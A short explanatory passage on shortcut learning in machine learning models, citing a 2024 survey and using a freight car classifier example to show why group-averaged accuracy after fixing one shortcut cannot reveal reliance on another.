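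*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of shortcuts in language models, cites evidence that reducing one shortcut can increase a model's dependence on others, and adds that the problem is harder when some shortcuts are unknown. Groups defined by one cue can't reveal a model's dependence on a second, which is another reason to inspect the model again after a repair. For example, the freight car classifier's accuracy after the repair is an average over groups defined by tracks, so it can't show whether the classifier now relies more on graffiti.
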